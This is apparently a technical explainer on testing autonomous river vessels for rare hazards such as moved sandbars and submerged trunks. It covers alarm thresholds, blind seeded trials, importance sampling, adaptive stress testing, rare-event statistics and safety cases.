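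For the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated a minute of motion at 1 knot. The chosen paths ended 3.5 metres farther from the fire on average, while continuing straight ended 4.3 metres closer. But one scene accounts for 19.5 metres, more than half of the total gain.

They also made five runs on the water with a small research ferry and a diver flag. They triggered the alarm by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to choose, and an operator ashore then took over by joystick. The controls blended the two commands as the operator's share *α* rose from 0 to 1:

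thrust = (1 − α) × software command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator command

The blend makes the handover smooth, and the software can resume if the link drops. However, if the software orders full ahead and the operator orders full astern, the thrust is half ahead at α = 0 and turns astern only once α passes one third. This hardly matters at 1 knot, but on a faster vessel an authority might reasonably ask whether the operator gets control "immediately".

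For river hazards, the more serious gap is that the software treats all visible water as navigable, so a path over a moved sandbar would pass its check. A designer would need to remove every path without enough measured or recently surveyed depth before passing the rest to the model. The method also assumes that the vessel starts from rest. At 4.9 metres per second, a vessel would cover 78 metres in the 16 seconds that the best model took, so it should slow down before querying the model. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may be faster and better at spotting flags.

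### When to act on a doubtful alarm

The expected-loss rule for sonar echoes becomes very simple when the only choice is whether to slow down. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real and on course for a strike, *C* the cost of slowing, *L* the cost of a strike at full speed and *S* the cost that remains if the vessel has slowed. The expected losses are

- p × L for carrying on
- C + p × S for slowing down

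Slowing is cheaper when C + p × S is less than p × L, which rearranges to

p > C / (L − S)

L − S is the avoidable cost of a strike. If a strike costs $300,000 at full speed and $50,000 at low speed, the avoidable cost is $250,000. If slowing down costs $500 in lost time, the threshold is 500/250,000, or 0.2 percent. The vessel should therefore slow down even when the odds are 400 to 1 against anything being there, which is a probability of about 0.25 percent.

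A stronger response needs to be compared with the milder one as well as with carrying on. Suppose that stopping costs $4,000 and leaves $10,000 of damage, because a drifting trunk may still bump the hull. Stopping is better than carrying on when the chance of a hazard is above 1.4 percent. But stopping costs $3,500 more than slowing down and avoids another $40,000 of damage, so it is better than slowing down only above 3,500/40,000, or about 9 percent. Between 0.2 and 9 percent, the vessel should slow down and keep measuring.

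The threshold is sensitive to costs that are easy to forget. If slowing carries a 0.1 percent chance of a $300,000 collision with a ship behind, slowing costs $300 more and the threshold rises to 0.32 percent. If one full-speed strike in a hundred would also cause a $25 million spill that slowing would prevent, the avoidable cost doubles and the original threshold falls to 0.1 percent. Money is a poor measure when people are on board or in the water, so an authority may set a lower threshold for such cases.

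### What repeated false alarms change

At the 0.2 percent threshold, one slowdown in 500 is for a real hazard. Five hundred slowdowns cost $250,000, the same amount that avoiding one strike saves. The camera monitor in the earlier example is well below this threshold, with one true alarm in about 1,900. Slowing for each of its 36 false alarms an hour would cost $18,000 an hour, so the vessel should wait for confirmation from a second sensor.

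The cost of slowing also changes with repetition. The fifth slowdown of a passage may make the vessel miss the tide, which could raise the cost from $500 to $2,000 and the threshold to 0.8 percent. But responding to an alarm costs almost nothing if the vessel is already moving slowly. When alarms cluster, it is therefore cheaper to stay slow through the whole stretch than to speed up and brake again after each one.

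A history of false alarms is also evidence about the next one. Suppose a designer starts with an estimate that 1 alarm in 100 is real, and gives that estimate the weight of 100 past alarms. After *n* further alarms, all false, the estimate becomes

p = 1 / (100 + n)

The estimate falls to 0.2 percent only after 400 false alarms. A human operator would probably have started ignoring the alarms long before then. If the next alarm is real, the estimate doubles to about 0.4 percent and the vessel should start slowing down again.

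This calculation is valid only for alarms of the same kind. Four hundred false alarms from evening glare at one bend are no reason to ignore a sonar echo at night. The software should count an alarm as false only if a second measurement has ruled out a hazard, since a tree trunk can pass under the keel unnoticed.

False alarms can also weaken the response to real ones. If each false alarm raises the chance that the operator will ignore the next real hazard by 0.1 percentage points, and ignoring that hazard has an avoidable cost of $250,000, each false alarm adds $250 in expected costs. This raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Letting the vessel slow down without the operator's confirmation removes most of this effect.

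### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mile-per-hour road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

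Slowing was the wrong response under the cost rule because it avoided almost none of the damage. Deep floodwater can carry off a slow car as easily as a fast one, while stopping on the dry road would have delayed it by a few minutes. For a vessel with a following current and a suspected bar ahead, slowing is often the better response because it avoids much of the damage, while a full stop may leave the vessel drifting without steering.

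On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow the conditions in which all 3,791 vehicles in the recall may operate. It also temporarily suspended service in the city, according to TTNews (2026). A vessel operator can close a river reach to its fleet just as quickly when a flood warning arrives. But vessels already in the reach can't pull over and park, so before they sail, the operator has to choose places where they can wait with enough depth and shelter from the current.

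## Building tests for hazards too rare to wait for

Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions only after a flood had swept one of them away. Developers of an autonomous vessel can look for such gaps earlier, but a trial on an ordinary river may run for months without meeting a dangerous trunk or a freshly moved bar. They therefore have to create the hazards themselves, in software or in the water. (All the worked examples below use invented figures.)

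### From recorded data to supervised service

The cheapest test replays recorded sensor data through the vessel's software and compares the output with labels. Replay tests perception but not the vessel's response, because the recording doesn't change when the software acts. If the software orders a turn 60 metres from a log, the next image still shows the view from the old course.

A simulation uses a computer model of the river, hull and sensors that responds to every command, so a team can run thousands of passages overnight. In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the vessel's real computers and controllers run the software while a simulator supplies the sensor signals. This exposes timing and wiring faults. For example, if an overloaded network delivers each sonar message three seconds late, a vessel moving at 3 metres per second loses 9 metres of warning. A pure simulation might never show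 that delay. The vessel then goes to a dock or lake, and finally into service with a person ready to take over.

| Stage | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Missed objects and false alarms on real sensor data | Effects of the vessel's own response, hazards that nobody labelled |
| Simulation | Bad decisions in thousands of combined conditions | Anything the simulator models wrongly |
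| Hardware in the loop | Delays, lost messages, overload, mismatched units | What a real sensor receives in water |
| Sheltered water | True stopping distance, real echoes, badly mounted sensors | Effects of strong current, river debris and traffic |
| Supervised service | False alarms and workload under real conditions | Most tail events, and what would have happened without the supervisor |

The IMO recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale test, but says simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing". It also allows the authority to issue a provisional certificate, limited to a set period and area, once the individual systems have passed their tests and the authority has accepted any simulation results. The ship can then start operating while its tests continue, with extra layers of protection, such as a mode of operation different from the final one.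 For a river vessel, that could mean temporarily keeping a crew on board.

A supervisor who takes over too early can hide a failure. If the supervisor steers away from a log at 40 metres, nobody knows whether the software would have turned at 30. The team can simulate what the software would have done after each takeover, but should count the takeover as a failure unless the simulation clearly shows that the software would have avoided the hazard.

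Trial records also need to be kept until after the next survey. The IMO asks ships to store their data for at least 30 days. If surveyors visit a reach every 40 days, the log of a crossing could be gone before anyone learns that the vessel passed over a new bar.

### Withholding rivers, seasons and floods

Developers usually set some of their images aside for testing, and the way they choose these images affects the score. Suppose a team has video from five rivers and sets aside a random fifth of the frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so almost every test image has a close copy in the training set, and the detector finds 94 percent of the obstacles. When the team instead trains on four rivers and tests on the remaining one, the detector finds 71 percent. The second figure is a better guide to how the detector will perform on an unfamiliar river.

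The same method works for other kinds of unfamiliarity.

| Left out of training | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| A whole type of object, such as every tree trunk | Whether the software reacts to a solid object of a kind it was not trained on |
| A whole river | How far performance depends on familiar banks and water colour |
| A season | The effect of low sun, fallen leaves or ice |
| All recordings above a certain flood stage | The effect of fast brown water, drowned banks and heavy debris |

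The team can train a detector five times, leaving out a different river each time and testing on it. This measures how well the training method handles an unfamiliar river, but the vessel will probably carry a different detector, trained on all five. To test that detector, the team needs a sixth river whose recordings it has never used.

Test objects can easily leak into the training data unnoticed. Many detectors start from a network that another organisation trained on millions of internet pictures, which may well include refrigerators and fallen trees. The network may therefore have been trained on tree trunks even if the team removes them from its own images. A trunk moored as part of a floating barrier may also remain in the team's training set under the label "barrier". An odd object built for the trial is less likely to have appeared in training than one taken from a list of common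 debris.

### A pre-flood chart for a post-flood channel

To test how a vessel responds to a bar that has moved, a team needs surveys of the same reach from before and after a flood. The team builds the simulated riverbed from the later survey and gives the vessel a chart based on the earlier one. All the other inputs can be correct. The team should also run the passage with a chart based on the later survey, because a vessel that stops on both runs may be stopping too readily.

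On the river itself, such a trial could put the boat aground. A team can reduce this danger by entering a draught greater than the real one. If the hull draws 1.2 metres and the software is set to 2.2 metres, the vessel should stop before a bar with 2.0 metres of water over it. If it carries on, the software has failed by 0.2 metres, but the real hull clears the bar by 0.8 metres, so the test officer can let the vessel continue. This method does not reproduce the effects of very shallow water on speed and steering, so those need separate tests.

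The vessel may store soundings from each passage and use them on the next. This is useful in service, but in a trial it means that only the first crossing tests the vessel on an unknown bar. The test officer should erase the stored soundings between runs and withhold the results from the developers until the trial ends.

### Placing hazards without telling the developers

A *seeded hazard* is a known object or altered condition that testers place in a trial to see whether the vessel detects it. Developers who know where the object is may choose a favourable approach or lower the detection threshold for that trial without meaning to cheat. In the Claytor Lake trials, the researchers anchored the foam target themselves. This was reasonable for showing that a method works, but it is weaker evidence that the method would detect unexpected objects.

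In a blind trial, an independent test officer chooses the objects and draws their positions at random. The officer keeps a sealed list and checks the positions before and after each run, since a current may have moved the objects. Some runs should have no hazard, because otherwise the developers, and any remote operator taking part, know that an alarm is always correct.

The IMO wants the plan for these tests to ensure that testing adds no hazards, so a loose log is unsuitable, even if realistic. Testers can instead hold a waterlogged tree trunk between two weights, below the real keel but above the false one. They can mark the area for other traffic and recover the trunk each evening.

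### Tuning on the test

A sealed trial loses much of its value once developers use its results to choose between versions of the software. Suppose a team tests twenty versions of a detector on the same forty hazards, and each version has a true detection rate of 70 percent. If their errors are independent, the best version will probably score about 83 percent by luck. On forty new hazards, it would score around 70 percent. Versions of one detector make many of the same errors, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. Luck may also have raised the score of the vision-language model that led the harbour tests.

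The usual remedy is to keep two collections of hazards. Developers may look at the first as often as they like while they choose thresholds and compare designs. They use the second only once, after they have finished changing the software, and it should contain different kinds of object, not just more pictures of the same ones. A detector tuned on painted drums may do well on other painted drums and still miss a mattress.

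If the vessel fails the sealed test, the developers should find out why. Once they have seen the test's hazards, those hazards belong to the first collection, and the repaired software has to be tested on new ones. A budget for only one sealed trial is therefore enough only if the vessel passes it.

### Drawing dangerous conditions more often

Seeded trials cover only a few dozen situations. Simulation can cover far more, but ordinary random simulation spends nearly all its runs on safe passages. *Importance sampling* draws the dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so:

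estimated chance of failure = (1/N) × the sum, over the runs that failed, of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here N is the total number of runs, xᵢ is the set of conditions in run i, p(xᵢ) is the probability of those conditions on the real river, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the simulation. The ratio p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the run's weight. If the conditions are 500 times as likely in the simulation as on the river, the run has a weight of 1/500.

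Suppose that a new bar lies in the channel on one passage in 1,000. A team puts a bar into half of its 1,000 simulated passages. The vessel runs aground in 40 of the 500 runs with a bar and in none of the others. Each of those 40 runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

(1/1,000) × 40 × 0.002 = 0.00008, or one grounding in 12,500 passages

With ordinary sampling, 1,000 runs would contain one bar on average and have a 92 percent chance of including no groundings.

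The estimate is only as accurate as p. If a new bar is present on one passage in 100, the chance of grounding is about ten times the estimate, and more simulation will not correct the error. The team should therefore also report that the vessel grounded in 8 percent of the runs with a bar. That figure does not depend on how common bars are, so another operator can combine it with the rate on a different river.

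The simulation must also give every kind of failure some chance of occurring, according to *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025). If the team varies the bed but never puts a log in the water, the estimate will leave out log strikes, however many runs there are. The method can also fail when the sampled conditions cover the real ones poorly, according to *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025). In the bar example, for instance, if one of the 500 runs without a bar had ended in a grounding, perhaps because of a faulty gauge, its weight would have been 0.999/0.5, or almost 2. That single run would have added 25 times as much to the estimate as all 40 groundings on the bar.

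The weights become harder to control as the number of conditions grows. If a simulation varies twenty independent conditions and each contributes a factor between one half and 2, the weight of a run can lie anywhere between about one in a million and a million. Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, avoid importance sampling for this reason. They use *splitting*, which divides the route to an accident into stages. On a river, the simulator might start 1,000 passages and stop each one if the clearance falls below 1.5 metres. Suppose 100 get that far. The simulator copies them until there are 1,000 again and continues, and 50 of these fall below 0.8 metres. It copies those in turn, and 20 touch the bottom. The chance of a grounding is then

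0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

Zaker and colleagues simulated two self-driving cars moving into the same lane. They estimated the very low collision risk using splitting, which copies the runs that come closest to a collision and continues each copy separately. Straightforward simulation did not give them an estimate. Splitting needs chance events after each copy is made, or all the copies end the same way. It should therefore suit gusts and drifting tree trunks better than a sandbar whose position is fixed before the run begins.

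### Searching for a likely path to failure

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures instead of estimating how often they occur. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation. At each step, it might shift the current or block the sonar for a few seconds. It earns a reward if the vessel has an accident and loses some reward for each unlikely disturbance. Over many runs, it learns to cause accidents through fairly likely disturbances.

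Suppose a vessel can run aground in two ways. In the first, its sonar fails (1 passage in 100) while a new bar lies in the channel (1 in 1,000). In the second, a gauge reads too high (1 in 200) during the lowest tide of the month (1 in 60). If the events in each pair are independent, the first combination occurs in 1 passage in 100,000 and the second in 1 in 12,000. The search should favour the second because it is more likely, even if the designers had thought only of the first.

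*Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) applied the method to a small passenger ferry. According to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), work on autonomous electric ferries has since moved to finding more diverse and unexpected collisions.

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) simulated a ship with a collision-avoidance system and two other ships steered by an agent. The agent could give each of the two up to five extra waypoints. It gained reward for collisions and for heading towards an interception, and lost reward for abrupt changes of course, so that the ships would move plausibly. The avoidance system was deliberately simple. It responded to a threat with half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard,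 and could handle only one ship at a time.

The agent trained on 100 traffic situations and caused a collision in 68 of them. The team then changed the avoidance turn from starboard to port.

| Avoidance turn in the test | What the agent had trained against | Collisions in 100 situations |
|---|---|---|
| Starboard | Starboard | 68 |
| Port | Starboard | 19 |
| Port | Starboard, then both | 55 |

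Most of the improvement from turning to port disappeared once the agent had retrained, so a developer who stopped at the second row might think the change had made the ship much safer than it had. A search trained to defeat the old software is a poor test of the new version, so the team should retrain it after every significant change. Each training run took Sitorus and colleagues about five days on 64 processor cores.

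These figures don't estimate the probability of collision in service, because the other ships were steered to cause collisions. The penalty for abrupt turns is only a rough substitute for data on how ships move. The 32 situations without a collision don't show that the system handled them successfully, because in some the other ships were too slow or too far away to reach it. The scores come from the situations the agent had trained on, so they don't show how well the agent would search in new traffic.

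Sitorus and colleagues argue that an agent that remembers earlier observations suits a simulation in which many internal values are hidden. Over five training runs, the agent with memory averaged 66.8 collisions, against 65.2 for the same algorithm without memory. The difference could easily be chance, since the results without memory ranged from 58 to 71. The results with memory were more consistent.

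A more important limitation for rivers is that the researchers already knew the system could handle only one ship at a time. The search exploited this known weakness, so the experiment doesn't show that it would find an unknown one. The test also involved only ships. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) notes that researchers have studied grounding prevention much less than collision avoidance. To simulate a moved bar, an agent would need to control the bed height, gauge error and sonar quality, with realistic probabilities for each.

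The simulator's structure would suit tests for rare hazards well. Sitorus and colleagues used *co-simulation*, in which each part of the ship is a separate module that exchanges only inputs and outputs with the others. A supplier can deliver its software as a sealed module, so an authority could test it without seeing the code. A team could also replace one module, such as the riverbed, and leave the rest unchanged.

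A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover a limited part of the possible failures. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) adds that neither stress testing nor probability estimation offers a guarantee, because they don't necessarily include every scenario. The two methods still work well together, since a stress test can find the conditions in which failures occur, and importance sampling can then draw more runs from those conditions to estimate how often the failures would occur.

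### What simulators get wrong

Both methods search within a simulator, which can be simpler than a real river. A simple sonar model sends out straight rays and returns a clean echo from the first surface each ray meets. It leaves out the surface reflections, salt layers and bubbles that disturb sonar in a real river, so the simulated readings often contain too little noise. If developers use such a simulator to set an alarm threshold that allows one false alarm an hour, they may get twenty an hour on the river. They will then raise the threshold, and the vessel will detect logs later than it did in any simulated run.

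Most vessel simulators can treat the bed as a fixed, hard surface because a single passage takes only an hour or so, but the surface must have the right shape. An echo sounder gives more warning of a smooth mound than of a real bar with a steep face and dunes on its back. A single hard bed also causes errors in muddy estuaries, where a high-frequency sounder may measure the depth to the top of a loose layer of mud and a low-frequency one the depth to the firmer bed below. The simulator gives both sounders the same depth.

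Half-submerged objects are hard to simulate because their appearance keeps changing. A real log rolls, dips under waves and collects foam on its upstream side, and its wet bark may be nearly as dark as the water. A simulated log that floats level with 5 centimetres always showing is much easier to detect. Pasting logs into real photographs avoids some of these problems, but the pasted log may have a faint edge or no reflection, and a detector may learn to recognise those flaws instead of the log.

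A team can check a simulator by placing an object in sheltered water, reproducing the scene in the simulator and recording the predicted detection distance before the trial. Suppose the simulator predicts an average of 45 metres for a soaked trunk, but the trial gives 28. The team may then adjust the simulated echo until the figures agree, but that match doesn't show that the simulator is accurate, because the echo was adjusted to produce it. The adjusted simulator still has to predict the result of a second trial with another trunk at another depth.

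A simulator can match the real average detection distance but have too little spread, so that it never produces the late detections that cause accidents. The team should therefore also compare the shortest detection distances, false alarms on empty water and stopping times. They could also take ten simulated failures and ten simulated successes and repeat safe versions of them on the water. If the vessel does equally well in both groups, the simulator is a poor guide to where the vessel fails.

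### What to measure

Scores for single images or echoes are useful during development, but a trial should follow each approach to a hazard from the first sighting to the end of the vessel's response. Four measurements cover most of this sequence.

| Measurement | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Detection before the last safe stopping point | Distance to the hazard when the vessel raises a confirmed alarm, compared with the distance it needs to stop at its actual speed |
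| False alarms per hour | Separate alarms per hour under way with no hazard present, counting a continuous run of alarms as one |
| Time to a fallback state | Seconds from the alarm until the vessel has reached the state, not until the software orders it |
| Outcome after the response | Clearance, position and distance from other vessels over the next ten minutes |

A detector can score well on individual images and still find hazards too late for the vessel to stop. Suppose a boat takes 200 images of each of ten half-submerged logs, 20 from farther away as it approaches and 180 while holding position within 20 metres of the log. A detector that finds the log in every close image and in none of the distant ones has a recall of 90 percent. But if the vessel needs 26 metres to stop, the detector would be too late for all ten logs.

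A detector can also perform better on the water than on a benchmark. One that finds a log in only one out of three distant images scores poorly, but if it takes a dozen images before the last safe stopping point, it will often detect the log in time.

The fourth measurement identifies responses that avoid one accident but cause another. A vessel that detects a log at 50 metres and stops within 15 seconds would pass the first three measurements, even if it drifted sideways onto the bank two minutes later. The ten-minute period is arbitrary and should be longer if the remote operator may need more time to take over.

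### A test plan for a small river vessel

The vessel in this plan is a 12-metre uncrewed cargo boat with a camera, an echo sounder and a forward-looking sonar. It draws 1.2 metres and travels at 3 metres per second over the ground, with a current of 0.8 metres per second behind it. After an alarm, it needs 2 seconds to put its engines astern, then slows by 0.3 metres per second every second. It covers 6 metres before the engines go astern and 15 metres while slowing to a stop, so with a 5-metre margin the alarm must come at least 26 metres from the hazard.

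A boat this small falls outside the main scope of the MASS Code. In Britain, the Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024) is a voluntary code mainly for vessels under 24 metres, with a chapter on certification and test procedures. Neither code removes the need to agree on pass conditions with the authority before the trial.

The first four stages prepare for a blind trial on the river.

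| Stage | Test | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 50 hours from a river and a season left out of training | No more than 25 false alarms |
| Simulation | Pre-flood chart over a post-flood bed, with logs at many depths and angles, and a stress-testing agent retrained after each software change | Developers have fixed every failure found or ruled out its conditions with a new limit |
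| Hardware in the loop | A false shallow reading in each depth sensor in turn, a frozen sonar picture, messages delayed by 5 seconds | The software orders a lower speed within 2 seconds of each fault |
| Sheltered water | Ten emergency stops, and a soaked log at several depths | Braking as strong as assumed, and detection distances within 20 percent of the simulator's predictions |

On the river, the team first repeats the emergency stops with the current behind the boat. If braking is weaker than in the lake, the team recalculates the 26-metre figure before continuing.

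The blind trial takes place on a river recently reshaped by floods. The old chart, corrected for the day's water level, shows 4.0 metres throughout the channel, but two new bars have only 2.0 metres of water over them. The boat draws 1.2 metres, but the test officer enters a false draught of 2.2 metres and a minimum clearance of 0.5 metres, so the boat should treat anything shallower than 2.7 metres as closed. The officer therefore measures the stopping distance at each bar to the 2.7-metre depth line rather than to the crest. The log, a waterlogged trunk 4 metres long, is held 1.7 metres below the surface, which is half a metre below the real keel but within the false draught.

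The vessel makes sixty approaches, all downstream and in random order. Twenty lead towards the bars, along different tracks and at different water levels. Twenty lead towards the log, which the officer moves and turns after each run. The other twenty follow stretches with neither. The developers have only the old chart and do not know where the bars or the log are. If passing traffic forces a takeover, the officer voids the run and repeats it.

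| Measurement | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A confirmed alarm before the last safe stopping point on all 40 approaches to a hazard | One late or missing alarm |
| False alarms | At most 20 in 40 hours under way, including the empty approaches | 21 or more |
| Fallback state | Holding position inside a circle of 5 metres' radius within 30 seconds of each alarm for a bar or the log | Any slower response |
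| Outcome | Ten minutes in that state with at least 0.5 metres of clearance at the false draught, and 20 metres from other vessels | Too little clearance, drifting out of the circle, or crossing the hazard |

The boat must pass on all four. Forty successes would not by themselves show how rarely it misses a log. A log 1.7 metres down also returns a cleaner echo than one just below the surface, so the officer can add runs that pass 10 metres to the side of a shallower log and measure only the detection distance.

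Suppose the boat detects both bars in time on every approach but raises three of its twenty log alarms late, at 18, 20 and 22 metres, and so fails the test. In all three cases the log lay end-on and returned a weaker echo. At 2 metres per second the boat would need only about 16 metres to stop, so a lower speed limit might solve the problem without a new sonar. The operator could propose that limit wherever logs are likely, but the three late alarms would still count as failures. The boat would need another blind trial at the lower speed, with the log in new positions, and a check that it can still steer when moving through the water at only 1.2 metres per second.

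## Judging whether the evidence is enough and keeping it current

Suppose the boat passes its second blind trial. The authority then has to decide how much the result proves, and for how long. (The figures in the worked examples below are invented.)

### What a clean record proves

If strikes happen independently at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of having none in n hours is e^(−r·n), which is about 5 percent when r·n is 3. A vessel with a true rate above 3/n would therefore go n hours without a strike less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the rate, and they call this shortcut the *rule of three*.

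To show a rate below one strike per 100,000 hours, a vessel needs to run for about 300,000 hours without a strike, or 34 years day and night. A 500-hour trial without a strike can't rule out a rate as high as one every 167 hours, or about one a week, though it doesn't show that such a rate is likely. If one strike occurs during testing, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the hours run, and the team needs about 474,000 hours in total.

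The same logic applies to detection trials. If a vessel detects 95 percent of hazards, its chance of detecting all of them in n independent trials is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 59. So 59 detections in 59 trials show, with 95 percent confidence, that the detection rate is at least 95 percent.

| Detection rate to show | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
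|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 95 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 473 |

The team has to choose a column before it starts. If it plans 59 trials, misses once and then extends the series to 93, it has given itself two chances to pass.

The boat's blind trial had 40 approaches to a hazard, so a perfect score would show a detection rate of about 93 percent, or 86 percent for the 20 approaches to the log alone. Both figures are too high because the approaches were not independent. All 20 approaches to the log used the same trunk. Suppose a sonar always detects nine trunks out of ten and never detects the tenth, perhaps because it is waterlogged. The sonar has a 90 percent chance of a perfect score if the test officer uses one trunk for 59 approaches, but a 0.2 percent chance if the officer uses 59 different trunks.

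Detection trials can still save a lot of time if the team also knows how often hazards occur. If a dangerous trunk lies in the vessel's path once every 20,000 hours and the vessel avoids 95 percent of such trunks, it will hit one about every 400,000 hours. Fifty-nine trials can then support a claim that would otherwise take hundreds of thousands of hours of operation to test, but only if the trial trunks resemble those in the river and the 20,000-hour figure is right.

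### How the evidence goes out of date

Both calculations assume that the next hour or the next trunk will be like the earlier ones. A flood breaks that assumption even on a familiar river. Suppose a fleet has 300,000 clean hours, which gives an overall bound of one strike in 100,000 hours. That bound holds only for the mix of conditions in which the fleet logged those hours. Only 6,000 of them were in high water, so the bound for high water alone is 3/6,000, or one strike in 2,000 hours. If the next year is wet and the fleet spends a fifth of its time in high water, the record no longer rules out an overall rate of one strike in 10,000 hours.

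A new river can change both how often the vessel meets hazards and how well it detects them. If there are ten times as many submerged tree trunks, the vessel will hit ten times as many, even if its sonar works equally well there. In shallower water or a salt-layered estuary, the sonar may also detect each trunk later, which would make the earlier detection trials a poor guide to its performance.

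A software update can be harder to notice because the river looks the same. Strictly, hours run under the old version are evidence only about that version. Suppose ten vessels each run 500 hours a month and receive an update every month. Each version then collects at most 5,000 hours, so the upper bound on the strike rate never falls below one in about 1,700 hours, however many years the fleet runs without a strike.

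Gathering all the evidence again after every small correction would be excessive. If an update changes only the layout of the operator's screen, engineers can show that the detection and planning code is identical. After retraining a detector, the team can replay every recorded encounter and check that the new version raises each alarm at least as early. This preserves some of the evidence about recorded hazards, but does not show how the new version would respond to hazards that the old one did not encounter or did not detect.

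### Estimating how much is still unseen

A log of anomalies can show roughly how many kinds of surprise remain. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

chance that the next anomaly is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all anomalies logged

If a fleet has logged 200 anomalies and 18 types appear only once, the estimated chance that the next anomaly will be of a new type is 18/200, or 9 percent. This works because 18 of the 200 anomalies would each be of a new type if compared with the other 199. The next anomaly is in much the same position, since it will be compared with the 200 already logged.

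If ten other types appear exactly twice, the 9 percent estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the true chance that an anomaly is a new type could plausibly be from 3 to 15 percent. With one anomaly every 50 hours, 9 percent means a new type about every 560 hours.

The method assumes that anomalies are independent draws from a mixture that doesn't change. A single flood can violate both assumptions by sending forty pieces of the same broken dock past the vessel in one afternoon. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts the log. If the team files a mattress, a refrigerator and a garden shed under "household debris", three types seen once each become one type seen three times, and the estimate drops from 9 to 7.5 percent without any change in the river. The team should therefore fix its categories in advance, preferably by the response each type requires.

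The Good-Turing estimate doesn't measure severity. The next new type might be an inflatable toy or a steel cable stretched across the channel. The estimate also covers only logged anomalies. Trunks that pass beneath the keel unnoticed are counted in neither the 200 nor the 18, so a falling estimate may only mean that the sensors keep detecting the same familiar things.

### Koopman's heavy tail

How fast the estimate falls depends on how the types are distributed. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, examined the consequences for self-driving cars in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). He criticised the practice of driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. This works well if a few kinds of surprise cause most of the trouble, but if the trouble comes from a vast number of kinds, each extremely rare, removing one barely changes the total.

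In the invented comparison below, surprises occur at the same overall rate on two rivers, and the developers permanently fix each kind after it first occurs.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 10,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 10,000 hours | 10 million hours |
| Any surprise occurs once in | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Kinds fixed after 100,000 hours | All 10, almost certainly | About 100 |
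| Rate of surprises afterwards | Close to zero | One in 1,010 hours |

On the second river, a hundred successful repairs reduce the rate by 1 percent. Koopman concludes that a vehicle must also detect that it is facing a surprise and stay safe without knowing what the surprise is.

A fleet can get some idea of whether its river has only ten kinds of anomaly or a heavy tail of rare ones by repeating the Good-Turing calculation as its log grows. With ten kinds, the estimated chance that the next anomaly will be of a new kind soon falls to zero. With a heavy tail, it may fall only in inverse proportion to the square root of the log's size. The fleet in the example would then need 20,000 anomalies, or a million hours, to get from 9 percent to 0.9 percent.

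The same shortage of evidence is a reason to deploy vessels in stages. Nobody can list all of a river's unexpected hazards in advance, so a vessel has to encounter them on the water, with a supervisor to limit the damage and operating limits that widen only as its record improves. Kasimatis expects adoption to be gradual, with decision support and limited remote control becoming widespread before full autonomy. He cites the container ship *Yara Birkeland*, which has operated under human supervision since 2022, as an example already in service.

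Staged deployment is a sensible way to limit harm, but it can't provide the statistical proof that Koopman found missing. Four full years under way without a strike would give a ship a record of about 35,000 hours, which would only put an upper bound on its strike rate of one in about 12,000 hours. Human supervision helps least with moved bars and submerged trunks, because a person can't see them either.

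The heavy-tail argument also has a weak point, at least for vessels. It is based on the number of kinds of surprise, but safety depends on how many different responses they require. A moved bar, a sunken container and a gauge that reads too high are three kinds of surprise, but a rule to stop at 1 metre of measured clearance covers all of them if the sensor measures far enough ahead. If many rare causes lead to the same few dangers (too little water, something solid ahead, loss of position), a vessel can be ready for causes that nobody has met. How far this holds on a real river has to be tested. It seems to hold better for groundings than for encounters with people, where the right response depends on what the people are doing.

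This suggests using the early stages to limit the harm an accident could cause, as well as to collect anomalies. An operator might begin at low speed, over a soft bottom, with cargo that would not pollute the river. The operator should not widen the vessel's operating limits merely because the list of known problems has become shorter.

### Joining the parts in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Its main claim might be that a boat will hit a dangerous tree trunk less than once in 100,000 hours on one named river. Narrower claims support the main one, and each needs evidence and a statement of what would disprove it.

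| Part | Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | The boat stays in port when the river carries heavy debris | Gauge records, tests with a missing reading | A voyage that continued into a flood |
| Sensing | It detects at least 95 percent of trunks in time to stop | 59 blind trials with different trunks | Late alarms in service |
| Monitoring | It slows down when its sonar range shrinks | Trials in bubbles and layered water | A short range in the log with no change of speed |
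| Response | At least 98 percent of its stops end safely | 149 emergency stops in the current | Drifting onto a bank after an alarm |
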